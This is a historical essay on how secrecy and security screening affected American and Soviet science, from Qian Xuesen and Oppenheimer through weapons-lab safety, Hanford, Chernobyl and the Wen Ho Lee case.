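Qian Xuesen, a Chinese aerodynamicist, came to the United States in 1935 and helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. He received a clearance during the war although he was not a citizen, and in 1945 the Army Air Forces sent him to Germany to question rocket engineers. In 1949 he applied for American citizenship.

In June 1950 the FBI accused Qian Xuesen of having belonged to a communist group in Pasadena in the late 1930s, which he denied, and the government withdrew his clearance. He soon decided to return to China, but officials stopped him, seized his papers and detained him for about two weeks. They never charged him with espionage. In 1951 the immigration service ordered his deportation as a former communist, but the government forbade him to leave because he knew too much. He remained largely confined to Los Angeles County, teaching at the California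 Institute of Technology (Caltech), until the American and Chinese governments negotiated his departure in 1955. The next year he became head of China's first missile research institute.

The United States held him so that his military knowledge would go out of date, and to some extent it must have. But he kept up with open research and published a textbook on control theory in 1954, and China probably valued him for his general ability to organise and teach a new field. Withdrawing his clearance protected only secrets he had not yet learned, and it gave him a reason to take what he already knew to a hostile country.

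China would very likely have built missiles without Qian, though perhaps some years later. Its first missile was a copy of a Soviet one, Soviet engineers helped until 1960, and Qian was one of many scientists on the programme. The common claim that the United States gave China its missile programme by deporting him therefore goes too far. Dan Kimball, a senior Navy official at the time, reportedly called the deportation the stupidest thing the country ever did. Qian might have left America even if he had kept his clearance, since his father was in China and the two countries went to war in Korea that autumn, but his citizenship application suggests that he had meant to stay.

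The case's effect on other scientists is harder to establish. Caltech's president and several colleagues lobbied for Qian. Hundreds of other Chinese students and scholars also went home in the 1950s, but family ties and patriotism drew many of them, and nobody knows how many left because of his treatment. Critics of much later prosecutions of Chinese-born scientists still cite his case as a warning.

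### J. Robert Oppenheimer

By 1953 Oppenheimer was the most famous scientific adviser in the country. The AEC had reviewed his file and cleared him in 1947, already knowing about his communist friends and relatives. In 1949 he chaired an AEC committee that advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. In December 1953, after a former congressional aide told the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent, the AEC suspended his clearance. The charges covered his old associations, his false statements to security officers in 1943 about an approach on behalf of the Soviets, and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb.

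A three-man board heard J. Robert Oppenheimer's case for about four weeks in April and May 1954. It found him loyal and discreet with secrets, but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, partly because of his lack of enthusiasm for the hydrogen bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission upheld the result four to one on different grounds, stressing defects in his character and his associations. The commission voted a day before his consulting contract ran out. It could have ended his access by not renewing the contract, so protecting secrets can hardly have been the only purpose.

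Oppenheimer's hearing was unfair beyond the usual secrecy about informants. The FBI tapped his telephone and passed on reports of his conversations with his lawyers. The lawyers had no clearance and had to leave the room when witnesses discussed secrets. In December 2022 Jennifer Granholm, the Secretary of Energy, vacated the decision because the AEC had "failed to follow its own rules". According to the online account *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, Granholm found these failures material to the fairness of the proceeding but did not address the merits of the case, so the order leaves open whether a fair board would have cleared him.

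The government lost Oppenheimer's advice, and his colleagues were angry. Hundreds of scientists at Los Alamos signed a protest, and many physicists shunned Edward Teller for testifying against him. Vannevar Bush told the board that it should never judge a man's fitness to serve his country by the strong opinions he had expressed. In *Kicking Joe McCarthy Out of the Lab*, the biochemist Edsall remembers the news as a "powerful blow" to scientists already worried about political interference in research grants.

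The record of the best-known advisers doesn't fit well with many writers' further claim that the case drove independent scientists out of advising the government. Isidor Rabi and Hans Bethe both testified for Oppenheimer and went on advising Eisenhower. Bethe led a study of a nuclear test ban in 1958, when Teller and the AEC's leaders opposed a ban. But eminent men with secure university posts had the least to fear. A junior scientist at a weapons laboratory who read that the board had held an adviser's advice against him might well have decided to say less, and would have left no record of doing so.

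### Counting the damage

The best figures on scientists' careers come from the University of California, whose president, Robert Sproul, proposed an anti-communist oath for staff in March 1949. Most of the faculty needed no clearance, so the dispute over the oath shows the effects of political screening largely without those of secrecy.

In February 1951 a committee of the faculty's Academic Senate counted the losses. The biochemist Wendell Stanley chaired the committee, and its report was called *The consequences of the abrogation of tenure*, according to The Bancroft Library's *Guide to the Records of the Committee on Academic Freedom*. *The loyalty oath* (McKay, 1998), an article in the student newspaper of the university's Los Angeles campus, gives the totals: 26 faculty members ejected, 37 who resigned in protest, 47 people who refused job offers and 55 dropped courses. UC Irvine says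 the Regents, the governing board, dismissed 31 Senate faculty in August 1950.

The committee was a party to the dispute, and its totals have no baseline, such as the number of people who turned down offers in an ordinary year. The totals could also be too low, because David Saxon, a physicist who lost his post for refusing to sign, told McKay that some colleagues signed and then left without giving a reason. Saxon returned after about two years and later became the university's president.

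The reasons for individual departures are easy to get wrong. *Panofsky Agonistes* (Jackson 2008) describes the university as "seriously damaged" and follows Wolfgang Panofsky, a young Berkeley physicist who moved to Stanford in 1951 and later directed its linear accelerator. It also blames the loyalty oath for Robert Serber's departure, but Crease (2009) pointed out in a letter to Physics Today that Serber had signed the oath and left mainly because of a rift between Oppenheimer and Ernest Lawrence, the head of Berkeley's Radiation Laboratory.

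The university also ran Los Alamos, whose employees had to sign the same oath. In another of the letters, *Berkeley loyalty oath tested politics, fear—not loyalty* (2009), a physicist who arrived at Los Alamos in June 1950 recalls that only 2 of some 3,000 staff refused, one of them John Manley. If that memory is right, the weapons laboratory lost almost nobody over the oath. Its scientists had already accepted an FBI investigation, so anyone who strongly objected to political screening had probably gone elsewhere, and signing the oath was a small further step for the rest.

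Fear among people who kept their jobs is even harder to measure. Jahoda and Cook interviewed 70 federal professionals and 15 university teachers, and warned that the sample was not representative. Most of the federal employees did not distinguish between official loyalty checks, Senator Joseph McCarthy's accusations and private blacklists. Even a narrow, fair clearance procedure might therefore have frightened people because of what McCarthy was doing. Later writers have sometimes assumed such effects without checking. Weintraub (2016), in *McCarthyism and the Mathematization of Economics*, found no good evidence, and some evidence to the contrary, for the generally accepted view among historians that fear of McCarthyism pushed economists towards mathematics because it looked politically safe.

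The best-known study to apply a stronger method to this period is about Hollywood. *McCarthyism, Media, and Political Repression* (Tan and Wang, 2024) uses a difference-in-differences design and data on people and films from 1930 to 1970. It compares how careers changed after an accusation with how the careers of similar people changed over the same years. Accused actors and screenwriters suffered a setback that lasted a decade or more. No comparable study of scientists seems to exist. Scientists may have lost less, since a physicist without a clearance could often teach or work abroad, while a few studios controlled much of the work in film.

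## Research quality and safety inside closed nuclear laboratories, 1950s to 1990s

Most scientists at the weapons laboratories kept their clearances, and secrecy probably affected their daily work more than loyalty boards did. In open science, outside experts check a paper for mistakes before a journal publishes it, and afterwards anyone can try to repeat the work. Few people could read a classified report, and they might not include an expert on its subject. Quist thinks the resulting errors may be among the most expensive consequences of classification. Nobody knows how much classified writing exists, but according to *Removing Knowledge* it is probably much more than the Library of Congress's roughly 7.5 billion pages. Much of it has nothing to do with science.

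### Substitutes for open peer review

The government relied heavily on competition between laboratories. In 1952 the AEC opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, partly because Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence thought Los Alamos was too slow with the hydrogen bomb. The two laboratories competed to design warheads for the armed forces, so physicists at each had the knowledge and the motive to find flaws in the other's designs. Nuclear tests were a further check. Livermore's first device, tested in 1953, exploded too weakly to destroy all of the tower that held it.

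A test could still mislead if the instruments were wrong. Hoke's *Secret Science In Cold War's Aftermath* describes Livermore's underground test in December 1983 of Excalibur, an X-ray laser meant to use the energy of a nuclear explosion to fire beams at Soviet missiles. That month Teller wrote to the White House science adviser that the project was entering its engineering phase. Roy Woodruff, who ran Livermore's weapons programme, drafted a more cautious letter, but the laboratory's director would not let him send it. Physicists at Los Alamos then argued that mirrors in the detectors had glowed in the blast and made the beam look brighter than it was. Later tests supported them. The rival laboratory had therefore reviewed the work effectively, but the officials who had read Teller's letter could not find the objection in a journal, and the public did not learn of Woodruff's letter until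 1987.

Cleared scientists in the national laboratories also formed what Westwick (2000), in *Secret Science*, calls a "classified community", with secret conferences, secret publications and committees whose members overlapped. Scientists had a large say in which results could leave this community. Manley (1950), in *Secret science*, explained this to physicists who were waiting for the AEC to release their papers.

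The quarterly *Journal of Defense Research* was the nearest thing to an ordinary journal. It began in 1969 and printed only Confidential and Secret papers. The Defense Science Board (1985), a committee that advises the Pentagon, found that the journal's editors rejected 32% of papers after review and asked for changes to another 48%. The refereeing was therefore real, although the editors had invited 60% of the articles. But the journal reached few weapons designers. Only 3% of its roughly 1,200 copies, or about 36, went to the Energy Department's laboratories.

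The journal nearly closed because of the need-to-know rule. In 1984 a Pentagon review board objected that the journal's readers each worked in one field and didn't need secrets from the others. The science board answered that a physicist who works on lasers can apply those skills to other problems and needs to communicate with people in other fields. The Deputy Secretary of Defense agreed and kept the journal going. American intelligence agencies still saw a need for this kind of publication in 2013, when they founded a classified journal on cybersecurity, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A Forum for Classified Research on Cybersecurity*.

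Outside advisers were the third substitute. The best known are JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists that began work in 1960. Its members hold clearances and spend part of each summer on classified problems, then return to university jobs that do not depend on the weapons programme. In 1995 a JASON study led by Sidney Drell, a Stanford physicist, concluded that the United States could stay confident in its warheads without further nuclear tests. The weapons laboratories had long argued that they needed to test. In August 1995 President Clinton decided to seek a complete ban. JASON's independence is limited because it generally studies what a government sponsor asks it to, and the sponsor may keep the results secret.

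### How clearance shaped careers at Livermore

The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson studied Livermore's scientists in the late 1980s and described them in *Nuclear Rites* (1996). He had no clearance, so he got to know them in town and interviewed them outside the secret areas. New recruits often waited months for their Q clearance while investigators asked friends and neighbours about their private lives. Gusterson interprets this as a kind of initiation. People who came through it could enter more of the site and felt they belonged to a trusted group. They also learned to watch what they said, even to their spouses.

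Universities could not teach weapons design, so newcomers spent years as apprentices to senior designers, who passed on much of their knowledge by word of mouth. A young physicist might start with a small part of someone else's calculation and eventually take responsibility for a device that the laboratory exploded under the Nevada desert. A successful test made a designer's reputation, much as an important paper would elsewhere.

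Gusterson's later essay, *The Death of the Authors of Death*, describes designers whom colleagues admired but few outside physicists had heard of, because their best work was secret or unwritten. The secrecy and lack of written records probably helped the laboratory keep experienced people, who had little to show another employer, but they also made knowledge easier to lose. When the United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992, young designers could no longer prove themselves in the usual way, and the laboratories had to worry about losing what retiring designers knew.

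Gusterson's account of one laboratory suggests why criticism inside could be harder than the formal arrangements imply. Young designers depended for their careers on the judgement of a few senior people in the same building, and had no wider profession to appeal to. Gusterson did not try to measure the quality of the laboratory's work.

### The 1970 task force on secrecy

Some of the weapons programme's strongest supporters thought it kept far too much secret. A task force of the Defense Science Board (1970) told the Pentagon that it could profitably cut the amount of classified scientific and technical information by perhaps 90%. Frederick Seitz, who had warned against one-sided openness in 1955, chaired the task force, and Teller was a member.

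The task force guessed that tightly controlled information stays secret for about five years on average, and advised the government not to count on keeping anything vital secret for more than one year. It pointed out that neither Britain nor China had taken long to develop hydrogen bombs despite elaborate American and Soviet secrecy.

The hydrogen bomb is a weaker example than the task force thought. American physicists found the key idea in 1951, but Britain did not test a bomb based on it until 1957, and China did not until 1967. France tested its first atomic bomb in 1960 but did not have a hydrogen bomb until 1968. It spent some of that time deciding to build the weapon and paying for it, but its physicists also struggled to find the design. Evidently, a difficult design can stay secret for more than five years.

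The task force also argued that classification harmed American research by keeping useful results from other American scientists and stifling criticism. It suspected that classification was sometimes better at keeping information from friends than from enemies. Its examples included nuclear power, where research sped up after the government declassified the field in the mid-1950s, and the transistor, which engineers had developed almost entirely in the open. However, both fields were also heavily funded, as wartime electronics had been.

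The task force therefore wanted to keep research and early development open and to concentrate secrecy on the stage just before production, where detailed drawings and manufacturing techniques matter most. Officials would have to justify each decision to classify in writing and set an expiry date, usually within one to five years. They could enforce the rules more strictly because they would have only a tenth as much to guard. Some members would have preferred complete openness but accepted that the country would not want it.

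The 90% figure was a judgement by experienced people who had looked at only a few cases in detail. One member predicted that within a decade American weapons research would be "little better than mediocre" if present trends continued, partly because scientists in secret work were isolated from their peers. That prediction does not seem very accurate, since the laboratories introduced two major safety inventions during the decade. President Nixon shortened the usual periods of classification in 1972, but most nuclear weapons data remained secret under the separate rules of the Atomic Energy Act.

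### The Drell panel on nuclear weapons safety

The task force accepted that the government had to hide serious weaknesses in its weapons, at least until it had repaired them, but warned that secrecy must not stop people from recognising or fixing them. Twenty years later, a panel of three physicists found that some weaknesses had gone unrepaired for more than a decade. Drell chaired the panel. The other members were Charles Townes, one of the inventors of the laser, and John Foster, a former director of Livermore who had commissioned the secrecy study as the Pentagon's head of research.

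Their report, the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), compared American warheads with standards that the government had set in 1968. One standard allowed no more than a one-in-a-million chance that a warhead would detonate prematurely if it was in an accident. Sandia National Laboratories, which engineers the non-nuclear parts of warheads, had found a way to meet it in 1972. Its system has two switches called strong links. An operator's code closes one, and the motion of a normal flight closes the other. In an accident each has less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of letting power through by mistake, so the chance that both fail is less than

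1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

provided that the two failures are independent. A "weak link" that breaks early in a fire adds further protection. In 1990 only about half of the stockpile had this system.

Another danger was that a warhead's chemical explosive would go off and scatter plutonium without a nuclear explosion. This could contaminate roughly 100 square kilometres. The conventional type of explosive can detonate on hitting something at about 100 miles an hour, while a newer "insensitive" type needs at least 1,200. But the insensitive type has only two-thirds as much energy by weight as the conventional one, and only a quarter of the stockpile used it.

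| Weapon | Concern | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SRAM-A, a short-range missile on bombers that stood ready on runways | Its W69 warhead lacked the strong-link system, and a fire or crash could scatter plutonium or even cause a nuclear explosion | The Defense Secretary took it off the ready bombers in June 1990, and the Air Force later retired it |
| Nuclear artillery shells | A serious safety problem, whose details are secret | The government modified the shells quickly, then withdrew and dismantled them after the Cold War |
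| W88 warhead on the Navy's Trident II missile | Conventional explosive, in warheads arranged around a rocket motor whose own fuel can detonate | The panel asked for a policy review, but the Navy kept the conventional explosive |

The Los Alamos Study Group, which campaigns against nuclear weapons, says in *Nuclear Weapons Safety* that retirements had resolved most of the panel's concerns by 1995.

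Closed review had found the problem with SRAM-A, and people inside the system had raised concerns about it repeatedly since 1974. Repairs were then delayed as budgets favoured new weapons over fixing old ones. The safety review committees also had a conflict of interest, because the service that used a weapon always chaired them and most members reported to that service. The Energy Department post responsible for nuclear weapons had no permanent holder for more than three years.

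Some of the danger had come to light only in the previous three years, when faster computers let physicists simulate accidents in three dimensions. These simulations showed that the older two-dimensional calculations were inadequate and sometimes misleading, and that for some warheads the risk of an accidental nuclear explosion was greater than previously believed. Open publication might have exposed the weakness of the old models sooner, but few outsiders had computers powerful enough to run better ones.

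Secrecy's main effect was probably to make it easier to delay fixing a known problem. Bombers on runways carried the missile for 16 years after the first warnings, and it was removed within weeks of the issue becoming public. The weapons laboratories had by then recommended the same step, so publicity was not the only pressure. Still, people who lived near the bomber bases could not object to a risk they had never heard of. The W88 warhead is a different case because its designers knowingly traded safety for performance. With the safer explosive, the missile that carried the W88 would have lost perhaps 10% of its range or one of its eight warheads. Openness would have let more people debate that choice, though it would not have settled the debate.

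The panel proposed "Red Teams" of cleared people who had not worked on a weapon to look for flaws in its design. It did not recommend ending secrecy. Los Alamos and Livermore would each lead the review of the other's warheads. If a team could not settle a dispute with the designers, it could go directly to the Secretaries of Defense and Energy. In any dispute, somebody would have to prove that the system was safe, and a lack of evidence that it was dangerous would not be enough.

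### The record on accidental detonation

Defenders of the closed laboratories can find support in the same report. No American nuclear weapon has ever caused an accidental nuclear explosion. None had scattered plutonium since 1968, when the Air Force stopped routine bomber patrols with nuclear weapons aboard, although the government was moving weapons about a million miles a year. The laboratories had met demanding military requirements for small, powerful warheads, and they had invented the strong-link system and fire-resistant warhead cores in secret.

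However, the record can't show that the weapons met the one-in-a-million standard. The Pentagon lists 32 serious accidents with nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. If each had carried a 9% chance of a nuclear explosion, there would still have been about a 5% chance that none of them caused one. Some came close to causing one. In 1961 a bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A Sandia engineer later judged that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe. The Drell panel described the system as lucky as well as successful.

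### Hanford and Rocky Flats

The factories that made nuclear weapons were more dangerous to people living nearby than the weapons themselves. Hanford, in Washington State, began making plutonium in 1944. Workers dissolved used reactor fuel in acid to extract the plutonium, which released radioactive iodine-131. The iodine settled on grass, passed into cows' milk and collected in the thyroid glands of people who drank it, especially children. A later government-funded study estimated that Hanford released about 740,000 curies of iodine-131 up to 1972, mostly before 1948. By comparison, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station released perhaps 20 curies.

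Hanford's managers released some of the radioactive iodine on purpose. In December 1949, in an experiment called the Green Run, they processed fuel that had cooled for much less time than usual so that the Air Force could practise detecting Soviet plutonium plants. The plant released about 8,000 curies of iodine. People living downwind found out in 1986, when the Energy Department published about 19,000 pages of old documents under pressure from residents and journalists.

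Most of the early releases happened because the government wanted plutonium before it had effective filters. Secrecy then stopped people from protecting themselves. Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so parents who knew about a release could have kept their children off fresh local milk for a few weeks. The harm may have been smaller than residents feared. The Hanford Thyroid Disease Study, which federal health officials published in final form in 2002, found no more thyroid disease among people with higher doses, though researchers had to estimate those doses decades later.

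At Rocky Flats, near Denver, workers shaped plutonium into the cores of warheads. Plutonium can catch fire in air, and the plant had serious fires in 1957 and 1969. After the second, Edward Martell, a chemist at a civilian research centre in nearby Boulder, tested soil outside the plant and found plutonium. The AEC confirmed his finding but traced most of the contamination to drums of oil that had been leaking outdoors for years. Martell, who had no access to the plant's records, had forced the disclosure of a hazard that its managers already knew about.

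In June 1989 FBI agents raided Rocky Flats to look for environmental crimes. Rockwell, the company that ran it, pleaded guilty in 1992 and paid an $18.5 million fine. Officials also disclosed that about 28 kilograms of plutonium had collected in the ventilation ducts, enough for several bombs and enough to raise concern about a criticality accident. Plutonium production stopped in late 1989 and never resumed. The shutdown interrupted production of the W88 warhead, so neglecting safety eventually reduced some of the output that managers had tried to protect.

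Regulation was weak at both sites. The AEC and its successors owned the weapons plants, set their production targets and judged their safety. Independent regulators licensed commercial power reactors from 1975, but Congress did not create an outside safety board for the weapons plants until 1988. That board could recommend changes but not order them. The Energy Department also argued that the Atomic Energy Act exempted its plants from hazardous waste law, until a federal court rejected the argument in 1984 in a case about Oak Ridge.

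James Watkins, a retired admiral, became Energy Secretary in 1989 and that year began sending groups of inspectors called Tiger Teams to the department's sites. By 1992 they had visited 35 sites and listed thousands of deficiencies. Many were minor, and scientists complained that the inspectors gave paperwork as much attention as real hazards. Los Alamos scientists made similar complaints when their director halted work in 2004.

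The Tiger Teams also found long lists of deficiencies at laboratories that did little or no secret work, such as Fermilab, a particle physics centre near Chicago, so secrecy can't explain all of the department's deficiencies. Self-regulation was common to all the sites. Secrecy mattered most where the hazard reached people outside the sites, because they couldn't learn about it unless the department disclosed it.

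### Chernobyl

The Soviet nuclear programme was far more closed than the American one. When the reactor at Chernobyl in Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986, Soviet designers had known for more than two years that its emergency shutdown system could briefly increase its power. The fullest account is *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), usually called INSAG-7 after the safety advisory group that wrote it for the International Atomic Energy Agency. It reprints a 1991 report by a Soviet commission led by the engineer Nikolai Shteynberg.

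Chernobyl's reactors, of a type called the RBMK, were cooled by water that also absorbed some neutrons. If more of the water turned to steam, more neutrons were left to split uranium, and under some conditions this raised the power, which boiled still more water. Operators controlled the reaction by lowering rods that absorbed neutrons. Most rods had a length of graphite hanging below the absorbing part. When an operator pulled a rod out completely, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. When the rod was lowered again, the graphite pushed this water out of the bottom of the core before the absorber arrived. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the reaction there sped up at first.

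A few rods moving this way did little harm, but it was dangerous to have nearly all of them out at once. Operators were supposed to keep the equivalent of at least 15 rods in the core. Calculations after the accident showed that with only seven, an emergency shutdown would add to the reaction for the first eight of the 18 seconds the rods took to go in fully.

On the night of the accident, the staff were testing whether a turbine could power the cooling pumps as it slowed down. The reactor's power had fallen well below the planned level, and the staff had withdrawn almost all the control rods to keep it running. Shortly after the test began, they started an emergency shutdown, and within seconds the power surged and destroyed the reactor. INSAG could not be certain what started the surge but thought the rods were probably a decisive factor.

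There had been several warnings. In 1975 an RBMK near Leningrad had an accident, and a commission then understood that the reactor's design was responsible. It recommended faster work on the safety system, and nuclear scientists in Moscow proposed an additional, quicker shutdown system. But the official explanation was a badly made fuel channel, and according to Shteynberg's commission, the people in charge of operating the other RBMKs never learned the real causes. In late 1983 engineers measured the rod effect directly while starting up new reactors at Ignalina in Lithuania and at Chernobyl, in the unit that later exploded.

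After the 1983 tests, the chief design engineer informed the plants of the effect and said that he would limit how many rods operators could withdraw completely. He never imposed the limit, and INSAG concluded that the matter had apparently been forgotten. The operators thought that the 15-rod minimum was there to keep the power even across the core. Like the staff at Oak Ridge before Segrè's visit, they had a rule without the physics behind it, and they did not know that the minimum also kept the shutdown system safe. The control room also had no convenient display of how many rods' worth of absorber remained.

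Secrecy continued after the Chernobyl explosion. In August 1986 Soviet experts told a meeting in Vienna that an extremely unlikely series of violations by the operators had caused it, and they did not mention the control rods. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the chemist Valery Legasov presented this account and INSAG's first report accepted it. But some Western analysts could not reproduce so violent a surge from the published figures. They suggested that the rods had contributed, and Soviet experts acknowledged the effect in 1987. Open review by outsiders found the omission in about a year, even with incomplete data.

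By 1992 INSAG had withdrawn several of its criticisms of the operators. The Soviet experts had said, for example, that the rules forbade running the reactor below 700 megawatts, but no such rule existed. INSAG still blamed the staff for changing the test plan on the spot when the reactor was plainly not in the intended state. Anatoly Dyatlov, the engineer in charge that night, replied in Nuclear Engineering International that it would have been better if the reactor had met its own design standards. Legasov also changed his emphasis before he killed himself in 1988, writing of neglect by scientific managers and designers and calling the accident the "inevitable apotheosis" of the Soviet economic system, according to IChemE, the British chemical engineers' institution.

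Production pressure helped create the flaw. Planners chose the RBMK for Chernobyl because its equipment was the easiest to get, although it had the worst engineering and economic figures of the three options. The designers then burned the fuel for longer to save money, which made the effect of steam more dangerous. Weak regulation let the flaw through. Until 1984 the nuclear safety regulator was a division of the ministry responsible for the reactor's design, and it approved a plant that broke many of the country's own rules. The designers also didn't fully understand the danger, partly because Soviet computers could not model the reactor properly until shortly before the accident.

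Secrecy removed the last protection by keeping the crew from knowing what to avoid. This was probably the easiest of the three causes to correct. New rods and a faster shutdown system took years to install, but an honest account of the Leningrad accident and a firm limit on withdrawing rods would have required very little effort. Within six weeks of the explosion, Soviet officials had announced that operators must keep the equivalent of at least 30 rods in the core and leave nearly all the rods inserted by at least 1.2 metres.

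The Chernobyl accident also drew attention to Hanford's N Reactor, which used graphite too and lacked the strong containment building of an American power station. It did not share the RBMK's dangerous tendency to gain power as its cooling water turned to steam. The Energy Department nevertheless brought in outside experts to review it, shut it down for safety improvements in January 1987, and never used it to make plutonium again.

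## The espionage scare at the weapons laboratories, 1999 to 2004

After the United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992, its weapons laboratories relied more on computer simulations to check their warheads, and the simulation programs became some of the country's most valuable secrets. The laboratories also employed hundreds of foreign scientists on unclassified research. In 1999 the public learned that China had obtained American warhead secrets, and over the next five years the government tightened its rules for both foreigners and citizens.

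### The W88 and the Cox Report

In 1995 American intelligence officers obtained a secret 1988 Chinese document with designs similar to that of the W88, the compact warhead on the Trident II missile. The Congressional Research Service's *China* reports that investigators suspected the information had leaked from Los Alamos in the mid-1980s. They had some reason to look at the laboratories, because China had apparently obtained data on the neutron bomb from Livermore around 1980, and in 1997 the physicist Peter Lee admitted telling Chinese scientists about his classified work at Los Alamos. The suspects in all three cases were Taiwan-born American scientists at the laboratories.

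Newspapers made the W88 case public in early 1999. In April, US intelligence agencies confirmed that China had obtained nuclear secrets by espionage, but said only that this had "probably accelerated" its work on future weapons. In May, a House committee under Christopher Cox went further, reporting that China had stolen classified information on the W88 and six other warheads. China then had fewer than two dozen long-range nuclear weapons, while the United States had more than 6,000.

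There was therefore good evidence of Chinese spying, but only weak evidence that the W88 secrets came from Los Alamos. In April 1999 the FBI widened its search beyond the laboratory. By the time it turned mainly to the Pentagon and its contractors in 2000, the government had jailed a Los Alamos scientist.

### Wen Ho Lee

Wen Ho Lee, a naturalised American born in Taiwan, worked in the weapons design division at Los Alamos. The laboratory fired him in March 1999, days after the New York Times described the suspected theft. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage, but investigators found that he had built a private library of weapon design files. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Report on the Government's Handling of the Investigation and Prosecution* (2001), Lee copied more than 800 megabytes between 1993 and 1997, the equivalent of over 400,000 pages. He moved the files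 from the classified computer system to an unclassified one that outsiders could reach over the internet, then onto portable tapes. Investigators never found some of the tapes.

In December 1999 prosecutors charged Lee with 59 counts of mishandling this information. Stephen Younger, who ran nuclear weapons work at Los Alamos, told the court that in the wrong hands the codes could "change the global strategic balance". Lee spent 278 days in solitary confinement. In September 2000 he pleaded guilty to one count, prosecutors dropped the rest, and he went free. Judge James Parker apologised for the "demeaning, unnecessarily punitive conditions" and said that the government had led the court astray.

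The government's actions had not matched its warnings. It learned of the copying in March 1999 but waited until December to arrest Lee. The Justice Department had rejected an FBI request to put him under electronic surveillance in 1997, and officials did not seek surveillance again after learning that the tapes existed. The Senate committee questioned whether officials had used the harsh conditions of his detention to force a confession.

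Even so, Lee's copying was serious. The committee found that he had lied repeatedly to investigators and passed up several chances to hand over the tapes. Hugh Gusterson, the anthropologist who had studied Livermore, strongly criticized the crackdown but did not excuse Lee. In an interview in *Secret costs* (Morgan, 2000), he compared ordinary rule-breaking by weapons scientists to driving at 65 miles an hour in a 55 zone, and Lee's to driving at 120. Lee's defenders said that he feared losing his job and had been sending samples of his work to possible employers abroad. The files' legal status was also disputed. Los Alamos had kept many of them under an interim label for bulk computer data that staff had to protect but nobody had reviewed. It formally classified those files only after discovering the copying.

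It is harder to settle whether Lee became a suspect because of his ethnicity. The Senate committee called the charge of ethnic profiling unfounded, and a Justice Department review also rejected it. But Robert Vrooman, a former head of counterintelligence at Los Alamos, said that investigators had concentrated on Chinese Americans and ignored other possible spies, according to In The Fray's *Guilty until proven innocent*. Lee's own conduct, such as his 1982 telephone call to the suspect in the neutron bomb case, gave the FBI good grounds for suspicion. It remains unclear whether investigators would have looked as hard at a white colleague with the same access to the W88.

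Closer attention to what Lee did might have stopped him. In 1994 the government received credible information that he had helped Chinese scientists with computer codes, but nobody examined his computer, where the copying would have been visible. Tighter rules for foreigners would not have stopped him, because he was a citizen with a clearance.

### The moratorium on foreign scientists

Congress imposed a moratorium on new foreign employees, collaborators and visitors from "sensitive" countries such as China and Russia, though Energy Secretary Bill Richardson could grant waivers. Most of the foreign scientists at Los Alamos did unclassified work, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *After spy charges, foreigners feel unwelcome at labs*. Joe Thompson, a physicist there whose own research was unclassified, had to withdraw an offer to a young researcher he had spent almost a year recruiting.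 One of his foreign scientists left because he no longer felt comfortable, and a joint project with Russian scientists stopped indefinitely.

The security case for the moratorium was that foreigners might pick up secrets from cleared colleagues. The laboratory's Fellows, a group of 72 senior scientists, acknowledged this risk in a June 1999 report. But they pointed out that a leak would normally require a cleared American to break the rules, and they thought training and vigilance among cleared staff would protect secrets better than keeping foreigners out.

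*Report on Foreign National Involvement at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (Wilhelmy, 1999) counted 459 foreign nationals in technical jobs. All of them worked on unclassified research, which the laboratory used partly to attract people who might later work on weapons problems. In nuclear engineering, nuclear materials and radiation transport, well over half of graduate students in the United States were foreign-born, because the decline of the nuclear power industry had discouraged Americans from entering these fields. When Los Alamos advertised a postdoctoral job in nuclear materials, none of the 24 applicants was an American citizen.

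That was one search in an unusually affected field, but Los Alamos National Laboratory (1999) also published broader figures with the report. Between December 1997 and February 1999, 340 people applied for its postdoctoral posts. Of these, 53% were foreign nationals, and 41% of the foreign nationals came from sensitive countries. A citizens-only rule would therefore have excluded about half of the applicants, and a ban on sensitive countries would have excluded about 74 people, or 22%.

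The Fellows also had some evidence that people were already staying away. In February 1999 the laboratory chose five candidates, all foreign nationals, for its most prestigious fellowships. Three declined, one each from Russia, China and India, and the top two told their sponsors that the situation at Los Alamos was the reason. Such direct testimony about motives is rare in this field, but the numbers are tiny and the Fellows did not say how many candidates declined in an ordinary year.

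They reported that several other foreign scientists had left, but gave no total. They were arguing against the restrictions, so they had reason to pick the most worrying cases. One was a Chinese chemist, Feng Gai, who turned down a permanent job at Los Alamos and moved to the University of Pennsylvania. Gai told the Monitor that the Lee affair was part of the reason, though the university had also offered him a professorship and a new laboratory. Another was a Russian expert on turbulence whom Los Alamos could not hire because of limits on its spending on foreigners. He went to the University of New Mexico. Both men stayed in the United States, as had many of the scientists whom the government dismissed in the 1950s.

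The effect on people who stayed may have been larger. Officials had begun restricting information that was unclassified but "sensitive", a category so vague that foreign staff could not tell what it covered. According to the Fellows, many concluded that it was safer to avoid any subject that might count as sensitive. Some of the best mentors stopped recruiting foreign postdoctoral researchers because they could not promise them a future.

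### Asian American staff and the boycott

Suspicion spread to U.S. citizens of Asian descent. The Los Angeles Times' *Spy Scare Taints Labs' Atmosphere, Asian Americans Say* describes a list of incidents that employees gave Richardson in May 1999. One colleague had wondered aloud whether an Asian American employee had got rich by selling secrets. A manager had told another employee that "personal characteristics" would now affect people's careers. The newspaper cautioned that it was hard to know how widespread such treatment was. But security briefings that the Energy Department's headquarters sent to its sites included "clear anti-Asian statements" until officials removed them, according to Sandia Lab News' *Recalling Sandia's rich history*. Richardson set up a task force on racial profiling, and in April 2000 the whole department spent a day discussing diversity.

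Democracy Now! reported that Asian Pacific Americans in Higher Education, a California group, called on Asian Americans in March 2000 to boycott jobs at the federal laboratories, and that the Association for Asian American Studies followed in late May. Iris Chang, a historian of Chinese Americans, wrote that no Chinese graduate students applied for the top postdoctoral fellowships at Los Alamos in February 2000. By her account, ethnic Chinese candidates had usually taken roughly half of the ten finalist places until the scandal broke.

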